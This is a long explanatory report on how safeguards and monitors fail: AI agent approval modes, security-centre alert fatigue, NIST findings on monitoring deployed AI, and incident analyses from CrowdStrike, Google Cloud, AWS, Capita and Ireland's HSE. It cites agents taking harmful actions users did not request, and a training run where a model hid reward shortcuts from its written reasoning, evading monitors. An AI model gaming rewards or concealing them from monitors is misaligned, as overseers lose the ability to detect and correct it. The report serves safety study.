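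Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully.

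Many users had turned off some or all approval requests before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. A company that lists "a human approves every command" among its safeguards could be wrong about a large share of its sessions.

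### What security analysts complain about

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and handles the alerts. Some are in-house, while others are outside companies that watch many customers at once. In interviews, their staff describe problems that the simulated tasks in experiments leave out.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in Britain. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. Other interviewees explained that most such alarms are what one called *benign triggers*, in which the alarm correctly matches its rule but the activity is legitimate.

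One customer sells drop-leaf tables, and every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Another rule, which reports outdated versions of Java, is always accurate, but many companies run old versions deliberately and ignore the alarm.

Benign triggers are interface failures. The rule works as its author specified and the customer does nothing wrong, but the author assumed that no honest business would produce the pattern the rule detects. A more accurate detector of the same pattern would raise just as many alarms, so preventing them requires giving the monitor information about what is normal for that customer.

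In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said false positives were not a major issue. This does not necessarily contradict Alahmadi and colleagues, who asked different questions. An analyst can get many false alarms and still regard them as a manageable part of the job, especially if the team regularly adjusts its rules, as all 18 said theirs did.

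Their most common complaint was not knowing what was on the network, which 71% of analysts and 60% of managers raised. One manager had no full list of the company's devices and said this slowed the response. In the British study, an analyst's team spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, although the network team sat next to them.

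Outside monitoring companies have even less information, because their customers decide which logs and network diagrams to share and may withhold some. The companies' analysts also have a reason to pass on too many alarms. One engineer said that most are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raise a lot of them to be safe. This protects the analysts but leaves the customer to sort the alarms, and the customer may believe the analysts have already done so.

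Even a correct and timely alarm may reach someone who can't act on it. An analyst at an outside company said, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications". Another said the team's first response was fast, but only the customer could fix the problem. At one in-house centre, a device detected many attacks but could not block them, because nobody had approved the money to place it in the path of the traffic. The centre had paid for after-the-fact monitoring, although it knew it needed to stop attacks before they got through.

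In a newer field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. This is a problem if someone else has to act on their decision. A fraud analyst who writes only "looks suspicious" may be right, but the payments team can't tell whether the suspicion concerns the customer, the order or the bank account.

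### Who watches deployed AI systems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), describes similar gaps. It is based on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations.

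They identify fragmented logging as one barrier. When a system's parts run in different places, each keeps its own record, and combining the records is difficult. With several agents, messages take time to travel, so no log can capture what all of them were doing at one instant. In the retailer's case, the support team has the record of the agent's actions, the vendor has the scores, and the payments team has the commits. To find out why a bad refund went through, someone has to match the three, which is much easier if each record includes the refund's number and the clocks agree.

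In addition, the developer of a model often doesn't know how other companies use it unless those companies report back. Contracts and privacy law can prevent them from sharing logs, so one organisation may be responsible for spotting a harm that shows up only in another's data.

The participants also did not agree on who should do the monitoring. They asked who is responsible for fixing an incident, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another said it is often unclear what the plan is once monitoring reveals an anomaly. The security analysts described the same gaps in ownership and response, but in this field the usual division of work is still unsettled.

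The report lists concerns raised in workshops, which the organisers documented in notes instead of recordings. They asked directly about gaps and barriers, which helps explain why participants named many. The report can't show how common fragmented logs are or how much harm they cause, but it does show that experienced practitioners consider basic questions about responsibility unanswered.

### Is alert fatigue the right explanation?

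Someone who fails to act on an alert may have alert fatigue, but at least three other causes can look the same from outside: the team has too few people, the alert lacks context, or the person has no authority to act. The retailer could distinguish these causes by checking when the analyst opened each alert, what the analyst decided and what happened to the money.

| Explanation | What the records would show | What might help |
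|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | The analyst opens alerts promptly but misjudges more of them as they pile up | Fewer false and repeated alerts |
| Too few staff | Alerts wait for hours, but the analyst judges them well once they are open | More analysts, or refusing refunds that time out |
| Missing context | The analyst guesses or has to ask around, and does better with the full order history | More useful information in each alert |
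| No authority | The analyst makes the right decision, and the refund goes through anyway | Power to hold or cancel refunds |

Some measurements of behaviour support the idea of alert fatigue. Anthropic's testers performed worse as requests accumulated, and clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on sensors worn by hospital patients, covers 48 studies of alerting. Thirty of them reported mainly negative effects, and in some cases nurses ignored alarms or switched them off.

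Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed their fatigue on poor timing and alerts that didn't fit their role, as well as on the number of alerts. One doctor dismissed reminders that appeared on opening a patient's file, because the doctor had opened it for a different purpose. Some clinicians said that alerts they considered useless caused them no fatigue, because they had stopped relying on them. This would show up as low fatigue on a survey, even though it is worse for safety.

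The evidence on staffing is thinner. Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients, but their clinicians saw alerts during a visit instead of working through a queue. In Besanson's model, which does have a queue, waits grow faster than the workload. One manager in the American interviews said the centre would respond faster if fully staffed, and understaffing contributed to a late response at the British outsourcing company Capita.

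Missing context and missing authority have the most support in the interviews. Most of the people Kokulu and colleagues interviewed complained about poor visibility, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. But interviewees may find it easier to criticise their tools than to admit they have stopped reading alarms. Managers also helped choose some participants in both studies, and people in security may hold back details of their failures.

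Simulated tasks have the opposite bias. Layman and Roden gave every volunteer a complete guide and let them decide each case, and Anthropic's testers could block a command with one click. All the participants had the authority to act and none had a queue building up, so neither experiment could have detected problems caused by a lack of authority or staff. The experiments show that fatigue can occur, but they don't show that it explains most missed alerts at work.

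The distinction matters for the retailer because the wrong remedy can leave the problem unsolved. If the analyst can't hold a refund, halving the number of alerts will reduce distraction but won't let the analyst stop the money from being paid out.

### What happens when teams remove alerts

The obvious remedy for too many alerts is to send fewer. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate can fall this much even if pharmacists pay no more attention to alerts than before. Suppose they had received 1,000 alerts, overridden 930 and accepted 70. If the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, and still accept the same 70.

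Removing those alerts would still save time. But to show that people now pay more attention, a study would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts, preferably only those that deserved action.

Filtering can also remove real alerts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer first makes a quick, cautious judgement, then looks more carefully at anything it has flagged. In tests on 10,000 real actions, the second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The sample of dangerous actions is small, but the result fits a warning from a manager in the American interviews that a team can eliminate all its false positives if it accepts missing some attacks.

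Filters can also stay in place after the reason for them is gone. When a team silences a false alarm, it usually adds an exception to the detection rule, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in shared collections of rules. If the furniture seller stops selling drop-leaf tables, nobody will get an alert that the exception is no longer needed. An exception therefore needs an owner, as thresholds do, and an expiry date.

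Grouping alerts might reduce the workload without discarding as much. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they trust alarms more when the system combines signals from several sources, especially when they wrote the rules themselves for a particular customer. The interviews didn't measure whether those analysts catch more attacks.

Other remedies include ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts a person ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication safety, describes each as feasible in studies at single sites. The last is risky because the software could learn from a tired clinician's habits to hide warnings the clinician should have read.

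Practice may also help. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group learned to judge security alarms from sets where 52% were real, and another from sets where 12% were. When both groups judged a new set, the 52% group caught more of the real alarms and raised fewer false ones. A team whose daily alerts are nearly all false could therefore train on old cases with a much higher share of real attacks.

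Companies could judge any of these remedies more easily if they measured responses as Anthropic's vendor did, by inserting cases with a known answer. The retailer could add a few dummy frauds to the analyst's ordinary queue each month and follow each one until the payments system refuses it. The share refused in time would reflect fatigue, staffing, context and authority, and the step where a dummy got stuck would show which of them to fix.

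## Incidents caused by mismatched data and timing

Some companies have published detailed reports on outages in which one component's data or timing did not match what another was built to handle. These companies have logs and source code that outsiders lack, but they also decide how much to reveal about their own mistakes. The large incidents at CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) made computers or services unavailable, and none of the three reports describes an attack or forbidden action getting through. These three reports are good evidence of how a mismatch leads to a failure, but not of how often safeguards let harm through.

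### A field that the sensor never supplied

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs a sensor on customers' computers that monitors for signs of attack and can block malicious programs. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, an update to Falcon's detection rules crashed Windows computers around the world.

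According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), five components handled the rules:

- A definitions file listed the fields that each type of rule could examine. For a new type, which detects attacks through a Windows channel for passing data between programs, it listed 21.
- The sensor's code collected the values for those fields. It supplied only 20.
- An editing tool, built from the definitions file, let CrowdStrike's engineers write rules using all 21 fields.
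- The Content Validator checked each finished set of rules against the definitions file before release.
- The Content Interpreter, inside the sensor, compared the collected values with the rules.

The mismatch had existed since February 2024 but did no harm for about five months because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter didn't need to read the value. One of the rules that CrowdStrike released on July 19 had a specific pattern there. The interpreter looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

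The validator passed the update because the rules used 21 fields, matching the number in the definitions file. The engineers had written the rules with a tool built from the same file, so this comparison could never have shown that the file described the sensor incorrectly.

CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator, but the validator did the job described in CrowdStrike's own report, which was to check rules against the definitions file. The interpreter was more clearly at fault, because a program should check a list's length before reading from it. The incident therefore combined an interface failure with a component failure.

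If the interpreter had made that check, the computers would probably have kept running. But the new rule might never have matched anything, in which case Falcon would have silently missed the attacks the rule was meant to detect.

CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type several times. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases and a handmade rule file with a wildcard in the 21st field throughout. A stress test used a rule designed to match any value. Several releases to customers then worked because their rules also had a wildcard in that field. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new sensor version with the latest rules at that time, so it couldn't cover rules that CrowdStrike wrote months later. These successes were weak evidence about the 21st field because none of them had made the interpreter read it.

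The report, dated August 6, lists these changes:

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| The build tools check that the sensor supplies as many values as the definitions file lists | In use since July 27 |
| The interpreter checks the length of the list before reading from it | Written by July 25, due on customers' computers by August 9 |
| The sensor supplies all 21 values | Due by August 9 |
| The validator rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by August 19 |
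| Tests put a specific pattern in every field | Done for all existing rule types |
| New rules go out in stages, and customers can choose when to receive them | In place |

The check in the build tools would have exposed the mismatch in February, before any customer had the sensor. It also confirmed that no other rule type had the same problem. Releasing rules in stages wouldn't have prevented the first crashes, but it could have let CrowdStrike stop the update before it reached most customers. By July 29, ten days after the crash, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

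The retailer's dummy refund could miss a fault in the same way. If every test rule applies to "any country", the test won't reveal that the fraud vendor never sends a country. Each field the gate might use needs at least one test that depends on it.

### Blank fields in a policy

Google Cloud uses a gate called Service Control to check whether each request to Google's programming interfaces is authorised, complies with policy and stays within the customer's quota. On June 12, 2025, Service Control crashed worldwide. The outage disrupted checkout and payments at Ventrata, whose status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reproduces Google's incident report.

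On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the new version one region at a time, which normally limits the damage from a bad update. But the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release, so the new version appeared to work in every region.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with unintended blank fields entered Service Control's database. Quota settings apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and couldn't handle the resulting error. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

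Google had released the code gradually, but the data that activated it went out all at once, so the gradual release gave no protection. CrowdStrike's process had a similar gap. The company stresses that its rules are configuration data, not code, but the rules still determined which part of the sensor's code ran.

Google's report doesn't say whether the policy format allowed blank fields. Service Control should have been able to handle them if it did, and the database should have rejected the policy if it didn't. A missing value can be detected without knowing what the value means, so a simple format check could have caught this problem either way, unlike the problem with the retailer's score of 0.91.

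Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, which they had used everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first, but in one large region the copies of Service Control all restarted together and overloaded the database they needed. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before retrying, but Service Control didn't. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

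The outage also made it harder for customers to find out what was wrong. Google did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because its public status page had failed too. Some customers ran their own monitoring tools on Google Cloud and lost them along with the services they monitored.

Google promised to release worldwide data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. New code in critical programs will also start switched off, so engineers can turn it on for a few internal projects first. Google says this precaution would have caught the fault before it reached customers.

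### Should a broken check let requests through?

When Service Control crashed, requests that would normally have passed were blocked, so it in effect failed closed. Google plans to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open.

Failing open makes sense for quotas. If some customers exceed their limits for 40 minutes, they may slow the service for others, but they don't gain access to anyone's data. If an authorisation check failed open, however, a crash could let strangers read or delete customers' files. Google's report doesn't specify which checks will fail open, but dividing the gate into parts makes it possible to choose a different default for each.

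The retailer could weigh the two defaults in the same way. Suppose the fraud vendor's monitor is down for three hours, customers request 600 refunds in that time, and 1 in 1,000 refunds is normally fraudulent. Failing open would let through fewer than one fraudulent refund on average, while failing closed would delay almost 600 honest customers.

But fraud may be more common than usual during an outage. If a group of fraudsters notices that the monitor is down and submits 200 claims for $480 coffee machines, the retailer could lose $96,000. It could limit this risk by paying small refunds automatically, holding large ones and capping the total it pays until the monitor returns.

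Another option is to keep using the last valid data. Service Control could have rejected the policy with the blank fields and continued with the previous version. This works only for a limited time, because old policies can become dangerous. For example, an old policy could still give access to an employee the company has just dismissed.

A component can fail open only if it detects a failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a report on an outage in October 2025, describes how this affected AWS's customer support site. The site relied on another system for account information, and AWS had designed it to bypass that system if a request failed. During the outage, the system kept responding, but with invalid information, which the bypass was not designed to detect. The site accepted this information and blocked legitimate customers from their support cases for almost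 three hours.

Developers of AI systems must also choose whether content filters fail open or closed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filtering service that all Gemini models depend on. For nearly two hours, many customers received errors instead of answers. The errors suggest that requests couldn't proceed without the filter, although Google doesn't describe this as failing closed. Failing open would have kept the models available, but without a filter to catch harmful requests or answers.

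### An old plan that replaced a new one

The AWS outage began with a stale check, the type of fault that Lilienthal and Hong looked for in AI agents. It affected DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's other services use.

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, which converts names into numerical addresses. Two components keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, and regularly writes a plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies these plans through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so that one can continue if the others fail.

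Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's DNS names one by one. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

AWS's report gives the order of events. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides an automatic transcript of a later talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, which explains several steps in more detail. With the Enactors labelled A and B and times in Pacific time, the sequence was:

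1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the one in use. It is, so A starts applying it.
2. To update a name, an Enactor needs a lock that only one of them can hold. A fails to get a lock several times in a row and has to wait after each attempt. Meanwhile, the Planner writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up a much newer plan and quickly applies it to all the names.
4. B begins deleting old plans.
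5. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region. Relying on its earlier check, it replaces B's new plan with its own old one.
6. At 11:48 p.m. on October 19, B's clean-up deletes A's plan because it is so old. The main name now has no addresses, and programs can't open new connections to DynamoDB.
7. The Enactors can't install another plan, so engineers have to repair the entries by hand.
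8. By 12:38 a.m., engineers have traced the outage to DNS. They restore the entries by 2:25 a.m., and customers can connect again by 2:40 a.m., once their computers have discarded the empty answers they had stored.

Neither half of the race condition would have caused an outage on its own. The team had considered that an Enactor might briefly install an older plan, which would still list working addresses. Deleting a very old plan is harmless if it is not in use. But the clean-up was safe only if very old plans were out of use, and the installation step could put one back into use.

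The same team had written both steps, just as Im had built both mismatched parts in the shop experiment. Howard says the original design was correct and small details of the code had gradually departed from it, so the conflict wasn't purely an interface failure.

Step 7 prolonged the outage. Whenever an Enactor installs a plan, it also records the plan it is replacing so that an operator can restore it. Both changes belong to one *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. After the deletion, there was no current plan to record, so the recording failed and the new plan could not take effect. According to Kazuya's transcript, the Enactors would otherwise soon have installed a newer plan and ended the outage.

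AWS's original report described the causes only as "unusually high delays" and an "inconsistent state". Howard said that talking to customers had shown the first phrase was too ambiguous, and that the second probably was too. The report did not mention the repeated failures to get a lock or the record for returning to an old plan. This is a good reason to look for later accounts even when an operator has published a long report.

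### Why AWS's tests missed the conflict

Howard says a test of this code might run a million times without producing the fatal order of events. If a test did fail once, an engineer might run it again, see it pass, and assume the failure was a glitch.

Formal modelling handles timing better. Engineers describe the states a system can be in and the conditions that must always hold, and a program then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks one of those conditions. The DynamoDB team had such models for other parts of the database but not for this one.

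After the outage, the team wrote a model with help from Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant. The team used the model to confirm that the original design was sound, so having the model from the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage. The team then used the assistant to compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Some differences were simplifications in the model, but others had caused the fault. This comparison was probably the most useful step, because a proof about a design applies to the code only to the extent that the code matches the design.

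Engineers needed judgement to use the assistant's findings. When they asked it to find the problem in the logs, it pointed to the first failure at 6:49:33 UTC. The outage had started at 6:48, so the assistant had found an effect of the problem rather than its cause.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it worked on a fix. This froze the existing DNS entries, which was safe for a while because AWS adds capacity well in advance. The team had a fix by October 22 and installed it in every region by October 28.

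### Checking the version at the commit

Version numbers are a general way to make a check part of the commit. Each record gets one, and a program that wants to change the record does the following:

1. It reads the record and notes the version, *v*.
2. It prepares its change.
3. In one transaction, it asks the database to confirm that the version is still *v*, make the change and increase the version.
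4. If the version is no longer *v*, the database changes nothing, and the program has to start again.

A new plan's number, *p*, must also be greater than *v*. Suppose Enactor A tries to install plan 12 while plan 11 is in use. If B installs plan 40 before A commits, the database compares 11 with 40 and rejects A's change. A then rereads the record and drops its plan because 12 is less than 40.

AWS's transactions already contained a similar check, but it covered only the lock. The lock was a DNS record containing the name of the Enactor that held it and an expiry time. Every update first deleted this record, specifying the exact contents the Enactor expected, and then recreated it. If another Enactor had taken the lock, the deletion failed and so did the rest of the update. The check confirmed that the Enactor was allowed to make a change at that moment, but not that its plan was still new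 enough.

A second record holding the plan number could work the same way. AWS hasn't published the code for its fix, so it may have chosen another solution. The clean-up must also check, in the same transaction as the deletion, that no name is using the plan. If it checked first and deleted later, an Enactor could install the plan in between.

The retailer could prevent its duplicate refund by giving each order a version number. The database would refuse a refund approved on version 3 once the second chat session's refund had moved the order to version 4.

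These checks have several costs. The most obvious is repeated work. If other changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a program takes time *t* between reading and committing, its chance of success is e^(−λt). It therefore needs e^(λt) attempts on average. The table shows what this means for a popular product whose stock record changes every ten seconds on average:

| Time between reading and committing | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of attempts |
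|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (a simple program) | 99% | 1.01 |
| 5 seconds (a fast AI agent) | 61% | 1.6 |
| 30 seconds (a slow AI agent) | 5% | 20 |

Version checks therefore add little overhead for simple programs but can add a lot for AI agents, which often spend several seconds choosing each action. It helps to have each version number cover fewer details so that, for example, a refund doesn't fail because someone added a delivery note to the order. Making fewer changes would help too. Howard says that most of the Planner's plans were for changes that weren't urgent, and that fewer plans would have kept the fault from appearing. AWS could send these changes through a slower path, but it would then use the fast path mainly in emergencies and have less evidence that the fast path works.

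Slow programs may also keep losing to fast ones. This normally doesn't matter for the Enactors, since any of them can do the work. But only one agent usually handles a refund, so it should pass the refund to a person after a few failed attempts.

One transaction also has to cover everything that matters. DynamoDB's names were in separate DNS zones, each with its own lock, and AWS decided that a lock across all of them would add too much complexity. The retailer's problem is harder because its order database can't include the customer's bank in a transaction. A version check can stop the retailer from sending a second refund, but it can't reverse one the bank has already paid.

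The database that performs the check also has to be working and return current data. Other AWS services that use the same kind of lock keep it in DynamoDB. DynamoDB's recovery system has to work when DynamoDB is down, so it keeps its lock in Route 53. It reads the lock through Route 53's interface for making changes, because the copies that answer ordinary DNS requests may be slightly out of date.

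Finally, each condition in a transaction can block a necessary change, as the record of the previous plan did in the AWS outage. A strict rule that plans must be newer could also stop an operator from deliberately returning to an old plan, though the operator could get around this by copying the old plan and giving it a new number.

### Accurate measurements that led to the wrong action

Later in the AWS outage, a monitor and the component that acted on its results removed working equipment from service. After engineers repaired DynamoDB's DNS entries, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its connection to each of them. There were so many servers that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers broke this cycle by restricting new work and restarting parts of the system, but a backlog of network settings remained.

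AWS's load balancers have a separate health-check system that tests equipment and removes anything that fails. During the backlog, this system put new servers into service before their network settings had reached them. Some tests then failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system removed the equipment, returned it when the next test passed, and removed it again when another failed.

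This switching overloaded and delayed the health checks, so the automation moved traffic away from entire locations. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off these automatic moves, and the connection errors stopped. The failed tests correctly showed that traffic was not getting through, but the automation treated them as evidence of broken equipment.

AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way. The limit wouldn't correct a misleading result, but it would reduce the damage. It could also keep some failed equipment in service.

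A similar mistake cut the power to part of a Google data centre in Britain on October 20, 2026. The site had two main supply cables, and engineers had opened the circuit breaker on cable B for repairs. When a fault outside the site cut off cable A, a controller should have started the diesel generators. But its sensor measured cable B on the outer side of the open breaker, where there was still voltage, so the controller treated the site as powered and didn't start the generators.

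The standby controller used the same logic and sensors, so it made the same mistake. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the system blocked the command because it relied on the same misleading voltage reading. Batteries kept the servers running for only a few minutes, and the disruption lasted just over six hours.

The sensor correctly measured voltage on the cable, but the controller needed a signal showing whether power was reaching the building. Voltage on the cable indicated this only while the breaker was closed, and the breaker was open during routine repairs. Google Cloud says it has changed the controller to check both the voltage and the breaker's position, and has tested the generators by cutting off the supply in use. It also planned to check the settings at similar sites.

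### A penalty on the text that monitors read

Data can also become less informative while the monitor that reads it keeps working normally. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that made such reasoning less useful. Google wanted to penalise the model for taking shortcuts to a high score but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

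Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied only on the model's admissions could therefore have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it is only one comparison. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

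## Incidents in which an alert did not stop the harm

In the CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and AWS outages, one component misread another's data or acted at the wrong time. Harm can also occur even when a monitor correctly detects a problem and its alert reaches people. Public records describe three such cases in some detail: a theft of personal data from the British outsourcing company Capita, a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and a school shooting in Canada by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned about eight months earlier.

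### Capita: 58 hours to isolate a laptop

Capita administers pensions and provides other services for companies and public bodies. In March 2023, attackers stole personal data on more than 6.6 million people from its systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, later fined it £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives this sequence:

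1. At 07:52 on 22 March, an employee's laptop downloads a malicious file.
2. At 08:00, Capita's detection software sends a high-priority alert to the company's security operations centre. The centre aims to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour.
3. At about 08:50, another alert tells the centre that it is missing its target.
4. At 12:21, the attackers log in with a powerful administrator account.
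5. At 13:06 on 23 March, the software detects malware collecting passwords on the laptop.
6. At 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the first alert, the centre isolates the laptop from the network.
7. At 17:26 on 29 March, the attackers start copying data out. They take nearly a terabyte.
8. On 31 March, they deploy ransomware and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

The 08:50 alert was a poor backup because it went to the same centre.

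Capita told the ICO that its software had responded at once by stopping the malicious program. The ICO replied that Capita had left this out of its earlier answers and that the incident log didn't clearly confirm it. In any case, the program had already downloaded QakBot, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, which gives an intruder remote control of a computer. A person had to decide to isolate the laptop, and Capita said its centre could not do this immediately and had to raise a ticket. The ICO pointed out that the manufacturer advertises single-click isolation, and concluded that Capita could have dealt with the attack using tools it already had.

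The centre often had only one analyst per shift, while the ICO considers three typical for a company of Capita's size. From November 2022 to March 2023, the centre responded to between 19% and 29% of high-priority alerts within an hour. Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts. High-priority alerts did roughly double in March, but the centre had responded to an even smaller share within an hour in December and January, when it received fewer.

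A long queue doesn't fully explain the delay either. Suppose alerts arrive at random and one analyst handles them in order. The chance that a response takes longer than *t* hours is then e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average response time. If the centre responds to 25% of alerts within an hour, τ is about 3.5 hours, and a delay of 58 hours should happen less than once in ten million alerts. Real workloads come in surges, which make long delays more common, but the gap between 3.5 and 58 hours is large enough to suggest that the analysts overlooked the alert or kept passing over it. They checked the status of incidents by hand, and Capita said they escalated this one only after the software detected the theft of passwords.

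Capita also argued that the one-hour target was an internal ambition, stricter than its promises to clients, and that the ICO was exceeding its powers by commenting on it. The ICO looked at 16 similar services and found that their average target was just over an hour. It also noted that Capita's senior managers were already concerned about the centre. They had received a plan to improve it in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

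The ICO first proposed a fine of £45 million, according to its *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). Capita then settled and admitted liability. The fine also covers poor protection of administrator accounts, which Capita had failed to fix after at least three warnings.

The ICO found it more likely than not that a response within one hour, or even four, would have confined the attack to a single device. This is consistent with the timeline, since the attackers didn't use the administrator account until 12:21. But the delay may not fully explain the theft. The attackers didn't start taking data until five days after the centre isolated the laptop, so a thorough search, even that late, might still have prevented it. Under Capita's instructions, analysts had to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone did.

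### Ireland's health service: warnings without an investigation

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. On 18 March 2021, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Eight weeks later, criminals encrypted most of the HSE's computer systems. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, describes several warnings in between:

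| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike and a password-stealing tool on the first infected computer | No investigation |
| 7 May | The software detects Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | None until the HSE's security supplier sends emails on 12 and 13 May |
| 10 May | "Hospital C" asks its own security supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts | The supplier calls the risk low because the antivirus software has dealt with the threat |
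| 12 May | The HSE's supplier reports alerts on two servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE runs the scans the same day |
| 12 May | "Hospital A" tells the HSE that it is under attack, apparently from HSE servers | The HSE investigates the next day and concludes that the hospital is the source |
| 13 May | The HSE's supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asks the server team to restart servers |

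At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the attackers launched the ransomware. The HSE switched off all its systems to contain the damage, and many staff went back to pen and paper. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Recovery took more than four months.

The antivirus software could have blocked some of this activity, but the HSE had set it only to monitor on the first computer and on the servers. That setting can be reasonable, since a false alarm that shuts down a hospital server could harm patients, but only if somebody reads the alerts and can act on them. The HSE had no security operations centre, and nobody monitored the antivirus alerts around the clock. This was an interface failure because the software reported threats as configured, but the HSE lacked the responders that this configuration required.

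The HSE had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in security roles, for more than 70,000 devices. Most had a background in general IT. One employee told PwC, "security is not in my job description but I do it part time". The HSE also had a contract with an outside incident response service, but nobody recognised the emergency and made the call needed to activate it.

The people who received the later warnings ran the scan their supplier had asked for and looked up the addresses that Hospital A sent. Those addresses belonged to two HSE servers, but staff got the direction of the attack backwards and failed to connect the hospital's report with the alerts from their own software. PwC attributes the weak response to a lack of both expertise and a set process for handling such incidents.

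Two organisations facing the same attackers did better. Hospital A hired outside investigators, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. It was apparently Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, which the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) names as having alerted the HSE on 12 May. Ireland's Department of Health also brought in specialists, who installed software that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC thinks a similar response by the HSE would likely have prevented the widespread encryption.

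The comparison is useful because both organizations faced the same attackers in the same week, but they differed in other ways. Hospital A already had a suitable security tool, and its antivirus software had deleted the malware on several systems. The HSE is also far larger and its network was hard to divide into separate parts, so it might not have contained the attack as quickly. Hospital A avoided encryption, but the attackers had already gained access to some of its data.

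### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a referral

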